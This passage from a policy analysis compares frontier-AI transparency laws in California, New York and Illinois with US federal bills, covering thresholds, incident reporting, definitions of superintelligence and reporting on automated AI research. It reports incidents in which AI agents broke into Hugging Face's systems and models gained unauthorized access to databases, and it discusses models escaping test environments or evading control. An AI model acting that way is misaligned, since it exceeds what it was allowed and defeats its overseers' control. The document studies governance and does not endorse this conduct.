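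Unlike the final law, the original text, which Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions* preserves, covered some distilled models and measured a developer's size by spending instead of revenue. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models.

The small model trained on A's answers (model C) shows how these rules would have worked together. Training C took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that peak, this would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $56 million at $2 an hour. The original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, so C would have counted as a frontier model. But its developer would not have been a large developer until it had trained a second model of the same size, bringing its total to $112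 million. Under the final law, neither model would count as a frontier model.

As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* improves on California's law in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while California's law requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. California allows 15 days from when the developer "discovers" the incident, but its law does not define "discovers", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes.

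New York's law also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay for the office. The office can make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to ask developers how much of their research is done by AI, without new legislation. California's law grants no comparable power.

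### Illinois and the audit

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the state House had passed it unanimously and OpenAI endorsed it. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later.

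Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the main difference between Illinois's law and the other two. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis from July 2025 describes a version of California's bill that also required annual audits, but not until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement.

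Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

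For the first time under these laws, someone outside the company will routinely see the redacted material. However, the state receives only the redacted report, and if it asks for access, the developer may still redact on the usual grounds. The audit covers compliance with the framework and related duties, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had followed all its procedures without saying that its newest model could do most of the company's research.

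| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| State recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
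| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Trade secrets | Developer may redact published documents but must explain why and keep the originals for five years | Same | Same, but the auditor sees unredacted versions |

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a "disclosure statement", which lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners but includes nothing about its models.

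The state penalties are small for companies of this size. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. A company that valued a year's secrecy about its best model at more than a few million dollars might accept the state fines, although a lawsuit by an attorney general would also bring bad publicity.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine and the article on Mondaq describe the three laws as a de facto national standard because any major developer will operate in these states. A company could probably write one framework for all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

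### Closeness to AGI or size?

None of the three laws mentions AGI, and their triggers depend only on compute and revenue. A large developer that trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, would have the same duties as if it had trained one just above 10^26. Its duties would also be the same if the model could do any job a person can do at a computer.

Capability affects a developer's obligations mainly through the developer's own framework. A company might promise, for example, to tighten security once its models can do the work of its research staff. The law would then require the company to keep that promise and, if the relevant assessments concerned catastrophic risk, to summarize them in its transparency reports. A company that made no such promise would have nothing to report on the subject. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore disclose very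 different things, and the one that was more open would take on more legal risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap. It covers weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control, but not the automation of AI research. This could make all three more likely, and a careful company would presumably mention it in its quarterly summaries, but a less careful one could treat it as a productivity gain and leave it out. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, says California will need to respond to the "novel challenges" of recursive self-improvement, which it describes as AI fully automating AI R&D.

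The law's whistleblower protections do not fill this gap. They apply to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they protect reports of a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Rapid progress is not in itself a violation, and an engineer who noticed it first might not be a covered employee.

### How California will review its definitions

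By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer to keep them focused on models at the frontier and well-resourced companies. The department must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, consider the thresholds in other laws, and prefer a federal definition where it fits the purpose of SB 53.

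The department must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria are close to those Bommasani and colleagues proposed in their report for the governor, and they favor compute over test scores. If the department followed them closely, it would probably keep a compute threshold and debate where to set it, although Bommasani and colleagues also wanted policymakers to be able to replace the metric.

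If Epoch AI's projection is right, the threshold will soon no longer distinguish frontier models from others. The department could recommend keeping the current threshold for basic reports and setting a higher one for the more expensive duties, a compromise that would also suit the EU.

The annual recommendations are not binding, and only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but amendments replaced this power with the recommendations, according to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis. The European Commission has a similar power over its threshold and has not used it, which suggests that the power to update a definition quickly is of limited use if regulators are unwilling to use it.

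### The first year

The public has learned very little from SB 53's first year of filings, mostly by design. Outsiders can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but not the incident reports or the summaries about internal use. The state's first report on incidents, with anonymized and combined figures, is due in January 2027, but it may not be informative either. If it gives a total of three incidents reviewed, readers will not know whether one company had all three, or whether the companies that reported none were safer or just less observant.

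According to Mondaq, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting mechanism in early 2026 and gave developers contact details to use in the meantime.

Singer and colleagues write that hypothetical risks became documented concerns in the year after SB 53 passed, as models exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to databases. They still consider the law a critical first step, but want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of them now works at the state's Office of Emergency Services.

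The report calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify", a phrase from Bommasani and colleagues. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press coverage, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That criticism seems right. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 does not authorize it to inspect a company or test a model.

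John Bailey defends the general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good reason to keep detailed safety rules out of statutes, but also to make the reports informative, since legislators will need them to decide what to do next.

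### Regulating developers instead of models

The revenue test makes these laws partly about companies, and there is a good case for that. Regulators want to know many things about a company's conduct, such as how well it guards its weights and what it lets its models do in-house. A company is also easier to identify in law than a model, because it has an address and annual accounts. A developer may produce a new version of a model every week and combine several in one product, and it could dispute which versions count as new. A revenue threshold also spares small companies the cost of compliance, which was one of the California legislature's stated aims.

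However, the laws are only partly developer-based, because a large frontier developer's main duties apply only to its frontier models. Suppose model A's developer distilled A into a smaller research assistant, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and gave it to all its engineers. The assistant would probably not be a frontier model, so the quarterly summaries could leave it out, even if it did most of the company's research. A fully developer-based law would cover all the company's important models, whatever their training compute.

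The main objection to a developer-based trigger is that a developer with little revenue can still train a highly capable model. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 10^27 FLOP and sell nothing, because it wants to go straight to AGI. With no revenue, it would not be a large frontier developer in any of the three states, so it would not need a framework or quarterly summaries. Because it releases nothing, it would not need a transparency report either. It would have to report critical safety incidents but could not be fined under these laws for failing to. It could build AGI, by any of the definitions covered so far, without having to disclose it.

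New York's original test would have covered this laboratory, which would have spent far more than $100 million on computing. Spending is a better indicator of progress than revenue, because a company must pay for research before it can sell the results, and some companies may never sell them. But spending is harder to check, since a company that owns its chips has to estimate what its training would have cost. A law could cover frontier developers that exceed a threshold for either revenue or spending. That would still miss a cheap but very capable model, such as C.

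California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may need more legislation "at that time". But a small company that stays below 10^26 FLOP has no duty to report to the state, so legislators may not find out when more legislation is needed.

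## US federal proposals: definitions of superintelligence and mandatory reports

No US federal law generally requires an AI developer to disclose an alarming new ability that it finds in testing, such as an unreleased model's ability to do most of a researcher's work. Reuters described this gap in a September 2026 article carried by CNA. Existing federal and state laws cover particular kinds of harm. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

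Congress has debated stronger rules since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Representative Erin Houchin calling this the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Two senators had tried to define superintelligence ten months before the disclosure.

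### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a testing program for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developers of those systems would have to take part. The department could request a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and architecture.

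This is far more than any state law requires. The bill doesn't mention trade secrets, so it gives developers no basis for refusing a request on that ground. Other federal law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets, but a company might worry more about hackers, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model. The bill provides for classified testing but has no rules on how the department must store what it receives.

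A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release the system. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the department could probably ask for information well before release.

The bill's definition of superintelligence doesn't affect who must comply, because that depends only on compute. The department would use the definition when advising Congress on whether tested systems might reach superintelligence and what the government could do about it, including nationalization. This arrangement is sensible because developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, and a dispute over the vaguer term would affect only a report to Congress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI, finds only small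 problems with the bill.

### Could an official check the definition?

Suppose a later law did use the definition as a trigger. A system would have to show three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it showed them:

| Part of the definition | What an official could check | What would remain a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Works autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, toward broad objectives | The length of the tasks it completes | How long is "long", and whether test tasks are open-ended enough |
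| Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks" | Its results against a sample of people | Which people to use, and how to count domains |
| Could potentially modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", posing unprecedented risks to humanity | Whether it can change its own code or run its own training | Whether such a change could plausibly defeat human control, and how great the risk is |
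| "Can easily be modified" to show all three | Whether a skilled team can get it to do so in, say, a week | How much work counts as easy |

The first characteristic would be the easiest to make precise. For example, a regulation could replace "long stretches" with a 40-hour time horizon, although that is well beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026.

The second is roughly a definition of AGI, since a system that only matched people would meet it. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, which is how AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains the term. A reader who knew only the bill's name for this category would expect a much higher standard.

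The third is the hardest to check because it covers what a system could "potentially" do and what "could plausibly" follow. If a coding agent can edit the software that runs it, an official could argue that it might one day remove its own restrictions, and the developer could reply that its monitoring makes this implausible, even if they agree on every test result. The reference to unprecedented risks to humanity also has the same problem as defining AGI by its outcome.

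A system must have all three characteristics to meet the definition, so a developer could concede the first two and dispute the third for years. A disclosure law would be better if it dropped the third or replaced it with an observable one, such as a system training an improved successor without human help.

### A ban, a committee and a label

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system that either matches or exceeds people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". A system that equaled people in four of ten mental abilities would not meet the Hawley–Blumenthal standard of "most", but a prosecutor could argue that four is a broad range.

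Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the bill's criteria differently, listing abilities such as accelerating AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. These are easier to test than the ability to disempower humanity. But AI already accelerates some AI research, so the first criterion could cover existing systems unless the bill also requires the others.

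Vagueness matters more here than in a disclosure law because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison. Engineers need to know which models are illegal to train, and US courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague.

Congress has also used the term AGI in a law it passed. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act, sets up a Pentagon committee to study advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee's report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The section uses the term AGI four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". The missing definition does little harm here because the section imposes no duties on AI companies. If Congress copied the term into a reporting law without defining it, companies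 and judges would have to guess what it meant.

On September 29, 2026, the administration announced an executive order and a voluntary agreement with AI companies, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The order made the vocabulary more confusing by telling federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", though the law firm Arnold & Porter notes that it left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A term that covers spam filters as well as the best models cannot mark the point at which a reporting duty begins. Any bill about superintelligence now needs its own definition, if only to avoid confusion with the administration's usage, under which the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would apply to all AI.

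### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The bills with the most detailed reporting duties avoid the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence." In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), its main duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year, and report critical safety incidents to federal and state regulators within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft also provided $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),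 the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

The sponsors reworked the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, describes its three tiers:

| Tier | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
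| Large | Also $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The bill's tiers depend on compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do.

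The previous section's hypothetical laboratory, which had a huge model but sold nothing, would have avoided the main duties under the June draft. Under the FRONTIER Act it would have to report incidents, but with no revenue it would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no safety framework or audit. It would have to produce a transparency report only once it deployed a model.

The bill also covers incidents that California's law leaves out. U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model as critical safety incidents, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets loss of control to include any escape from a test environment, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face would require a report within 72 hours. The bill does not make clear whether this interpretation is correct, and the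 post recommends a clearer definition.

Such a report to Commerce must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, and later regulations could require more. Commerce would have no power to subpoena documents, so it could learn that a model had escaped without learning how capable the model was.

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball, comes closer to requiring reports of progress. It would define critical safety incidents to include the first time a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold in the developer's own safety framework. The framework would also have to state when the developer reports incidents to outsiders. A company could still set its thresholds very high, but if it reached one, outsiders would hear about it before anything went wrong. The FRONTIER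 Act's four kinds of incident do not include reaching such a threshold.

Ball's draft also unusually defines frontier AI research by its "express or foreseeable aim" of producing reasoning comparable to or better than typical human cognition, so nobody has to measure whether the company has succeeded. A company that tells investors it is building AGI would have trouble denying this aim, though a competitor that says less about its goals could deny it more easily. The duty to publish a safety framework depends on a simpler test, whether a company has spent $1 billion on AI research over three years.

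### Public disclosure and OpenAI's blueprint

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), which a bipartisan group introduced in March 2026, is about routine publication. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that the FTC would work with other agencies and then set disclosure requirements for the largest models. The lead Democratic sponsor, Don Beyer, wants the public to know how companies train and test their models without the companies "giving away their secret sauce". The FTC would have to write rules that separate what companies must disclose from what they can keep secret. A test score seems to belong in the first category and a new training algorithm in the second, but a list of training data could arguably belong in either.

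OpenAI published its own federal blueprint in June. Khan (2026) examined it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Under the blueprint, developers would publish reports on how they evaluate severe risks and track progress toward recursive self-improvement, with "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline.

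The proposals differ most in who receives the information:

| Proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | No rule on trade secrets; testing can be classified |
| FRONTIER Act | The same compute threshold, with higher tiers based on revenue and spending | The public for transparency reports; Commerce for incident reports | Developers may redact published reports |
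| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | The largest models | The public | Algorithms stay secret, according to Beyer |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No specific threshold | The public for reports; CAISI for evaluations | Developers may redact published reports |

The FRONTIER Act's grounds for redaction are a little broader than California's. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists "risk-prevention mechanisms" as well as trade secrets, security and public safety. A developer could have good reasons to hide how its safeguards work, since criminals could exploit the details, but readers need some of this information to judge whether the safeguards are effective.

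Khan's criticism of OpenAI's redaction rule applies to other bills with similar rules. The developer would write the framework and the report and decide what to leave out. An annual audit of whether the developer followed its framework would not show whether the report was complete. Khan recommends giving a regulator the full, confidential version and appointing someone to settle disputes over redactions. That would remove the main weakness in the state laws.

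### The "sound-the-alarm" bill

Reuters quoted the sponsor of a federal bill calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The Reuters article on CNA doesn't name the bill, but it is almost certainly Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act. The descriptions match, and PYMNTS, citing Reuters, says Moran presented the act as an early-warning mechanism.

The AI Incident Reporting Act is the federal proposal that comes closest to requiring developers to report progress toward AGI. According to Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office (*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*), the Commerce Department would designate models that met capability thresholds. Their developers would have seven days to report certain discoveries, including evidence that a model could "autonomously accelerate the development of more powerful AI systems". For the most serious cases,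 including evidence that a model could improve itself, Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. The bill would protect sensitive and classified information but let Commerce share reports with intelligence agencies and the police.

U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would also require developers to report near misses, which it defines as cases in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it. Suppose a model gives a student a working method for shutting down a power grid, but the student doesn't realize that it works. The developer would have to report the case because its safeguards failed, even though no outage occurred. Such reports are valuable because a more competent user might get a similar answer and use it.

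The phrase about accelerating AI development needs a more precise definition. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's Chris Lehane writes that AI already speeds up parts of AI research, and that agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He also says fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening. OpenAI would therefore have to report now if "autonomously" means completing a few research tasks alone, but no company would have to if it means running the whole research process. Commerce would need to choose a definition between these two for the seven-day deadline to be of much use.

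A second weakness is that the deadline starts when the developer discovers something, and a developer that never tests for self-improvement will probably not discover it. The act would work better if it required developers to run specified tests.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the incident that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It would require certain companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and to keep the ability to shut down their systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face incident began in an internal test with an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran may reasonably have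 wanted to avoid punishing companies for testing dangerous behavior, but the exclusion should end when a model leaves the test environment.

### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026:

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, with no later action in LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) |
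| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | Introduced in March 2026; gained another Republican co-sponsor in April |
| Great American AI Act | Split into separate bills; eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in summer 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sent to two House committees in July 2026 |
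| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers in September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act has moved more slowly than its supporters hoped. Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to amend the bill in September and add rules on containing models. By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. On November 19, Trahan's office outlined a new version that would preserve stricter state laws instead of overriding them, but a week later there was still no bill text.

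Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. President Trump resists anything that might slow the AI industry.

### Who should set and update the definition?

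Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the secretary of energy could propose a new definition of the systems the bill covers, but the definition would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That is about as hard as passing a new law. Congress could keep some control with less delay if new definitions took effect unless it voted to reject them.

Moran's bill has the Commerce Department set the thresholds. Commerce could act faster, but a secretary who disliked the law could set them so high that no model met them. The FTC would have similar discretion under H.R. 8094. Neil Chilson, the agency's former chief technologist, told Bloomberg Government that companies might be wary of FTC rulemaking because critics consider the agency politicized.

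Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposes a new standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates US brokers under federal supervision. According to The Indian Express, the body would choose and regularly update the benchmarks that identify frontier models, and would test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behavior. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the reviews could later become mandatory.

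Such a body could probably hire better experts than a government agency and replace a saturated benchmark within weeks. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. Any one of them could strongly influence a body that depended on its cooperation and technical knowledge. Hassabis also runs one of the laboratories the body would assess. A review shortly before release would come too late if a laboratory had already used the model for six months to help build its successor.

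The FRONTIER Act would instead have licensed verification organizations assess developers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea, praises the bill for letting these organizations improve their methods rather than fixing one test in law. The government could revoke the license of a verifier whose work proved inadequate. However, verifiers would compete for business from the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. Verifiers also would not decide which developers the law covers. That would depend on a compute threshold, which officials could apparently only raise, since *Congress moves at tech pace* asks Congress to reverse this. Officials could therefore not extend the law to a small distilled model that could do an AI researcher's work.

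Congress should probably set a compute threshold and state the law's purpose, and an agency should choose the capability tests and raise or lower the threshold as needed. A standards body could design the tests without deciding who must report. Khan notes that an agency changing binding rules must consult the public and give reasons. This slows the agency down but also makes private lobbying by the largest developers less effective.

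An agency could keep some of the tests secret. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, provides for classified benchmarks. But any secret test would make a poor trigger, because a developer could not tell whether its model had crossed the threshold.

### Terms that nobody can yet measure

Khan mainly objects that the most important terms in OpenAI's blueprint have no agreed measurements. These include recursive self-improvement, loss of control and even the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The evaluation and whistleblower provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which has no definition. CAISI would develop the measurement methods later, with the companies it would be measuring.

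The new definitions could take a long time to settle. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and Khan writes that four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Cyberattacks are much more familiar than recursive self-improvement. If Congress overrode state laws before the new definitions were ready, developers might have to file fewer reports for several years than they do now.

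OpenAI wants Congress to act before it adjourns. Lehane argues that waiting for a perfect law is the greater risk, and asks governments to develop common measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. That is a good argument for starting with duties that do not need such measures, such as reporting a theft of model weights, but a weaker one for making a company's obligations depend on "progress toward" something, since its officials and the regulator might disagree about whether there had been any. For now, a law could require developers to report facts they can record, such as which research tasks their models complete without help, and define recursive self-improvement later.

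## Proposals to report how far AI research is automated

Several groups want developers to report regularly how much of their AI research is now done by AI, rather than how close they are to AGI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) calls this the automation of AI research and development (R&D) and defines it as any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI R&D. The report presents the findings of an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025. It found that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice do little to make this automation visible.

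### Why automated research is an early sign

AI companies already use their best models to help build better ones. The better models can do more of the research, so the next generation may arrive sooner and do even more of it. If this loop ran fast inside one company, a law that required reports only once AGI was reached would not produce its first report until the process was nearly over.

Such a law might not produce any reports. Toner and colleagues point out that a company's systems could automate all of its research but still lack the data needed to perform well in other fields, and so fall short of most definitions of AGI.

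The workshop's participants worried that people would understand and control less of AI research as AI did more of it, and that everyone would have less time to react to new abilities. They broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible, but disagreed widely about how likely it was. It might also happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company.

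How much automation speeds up research depends heavily on the work left for people. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives a simple version:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

Here *a* is the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time people would need for it, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI is 100 times faster, the results are:

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up |
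|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

A regulator who knew only that AI did "nearly all" of a company's research could not tell whether the research had sped up 17-fold or 50-fold. The formula also shows that if people still had to do half of the research, even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace.

### The case that automation will stall

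People who expect slow progress think that humans will have to do some of the work for a long time. AI may write the code and run the experiments while people still have to choose research programs or operate data centers. Toner and colleagues describe two other reasons progress could be slow. Improvements could become so hard to find that even heavily automated research slows down, or researchers could keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Some observers see the automation of AI research as ordinary tooling, comparable to replacing paper with spreadsheets.

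By August 2026 the evidence that AI research was being automated was fairly strong. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. The paper also cites a simple forecast by METR that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

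There was weaker evidence that automation was speeding up AI progress as a whole. IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that progress had sped up starting with its Mythos models. METR has since assessed the acceleration at Anthropic (see the next section).

More data may not settle the argument between skeptics and people who expect rapid progress. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, skeptics could see a basic limit on the models' intelligence, while the other side could blame poor software that developers would soon fix. Toner and colleagues found that both camps can explain away most contrary evidence this way, which is a good reason not to make drastic measures depend on a single indicator of automation.

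The skeptics' argument is a much weaker objection to requiring reports. If they are right, the reports will require some paperwork but will show that people still do the hard parts of AI research.

### The ARI blueprint

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticized SB 53 as a federal standard, has published a detailed plan for such reports, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the plan in October, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers. The plan would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models.

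The spending test covers the hypothetical laboratory that was exempt from most duties under the state laws because it had no revenue. The compute test still does not cover the maker of model C, the small distilled model. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

A covered developer must report every quarter, whether AI does 5% of its research or 95%, so it can't avoid reporting by keeping automation below a threshold. The reports also cover all of the company's research, so they should include work done by a small in-house model that falls below the compute threshold. The quarterly summaries under the state laws can omit that work.

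ARI modeled the design on US securities law, under which public companies file quarterly accounts and prompt notices of important events. Congress would set four broad categories of disclosure, including one for safety, evaluation and oversight, and the regulator would write the detailed measurement rules. In each category, the main figure would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time AI had replaced, but only to supplement figures that an auditor can check.

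Developers would also report what proportion of the AI's output a human examined. Because a person can examine something without understanding it, the plan adds a test of whether oversight is meaningful:

- People can and do intervene before the AI's work enters the wider research process.
- The amount and speed of the work leave a supervisor time to assess each action properly.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
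- The review procedures keep people in real control of decisions.

If automation changed materially between quarterly reports, the developer would have four business days from discovering the change to tell the government. In the same filing, the developer would also have to state which safety measures in its own framework the change had activated.

All filings would be confidential, and exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act would protect any trade secrets in them. The public would get company summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to outsiders than the other categories. The government would also publish an annual report with combined figures. Even these would need some care, because with only a handful of companies covered, each could subtract its own numbers and learn its rivals' average.

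A developer could face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This protection is sensible, but developers would still have some reason to understate automation, because a filing could lead to an examination or stricter reporting. Under a separate emergency power, the government could also halt a dangerous project for 72 hours, or longer if it went to court.

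### What an official could learn from a filing

Suppose a company files the report below. The numbers are invented, and so are all the categories except the last. The arrows show the change from the previous quarter to this one.

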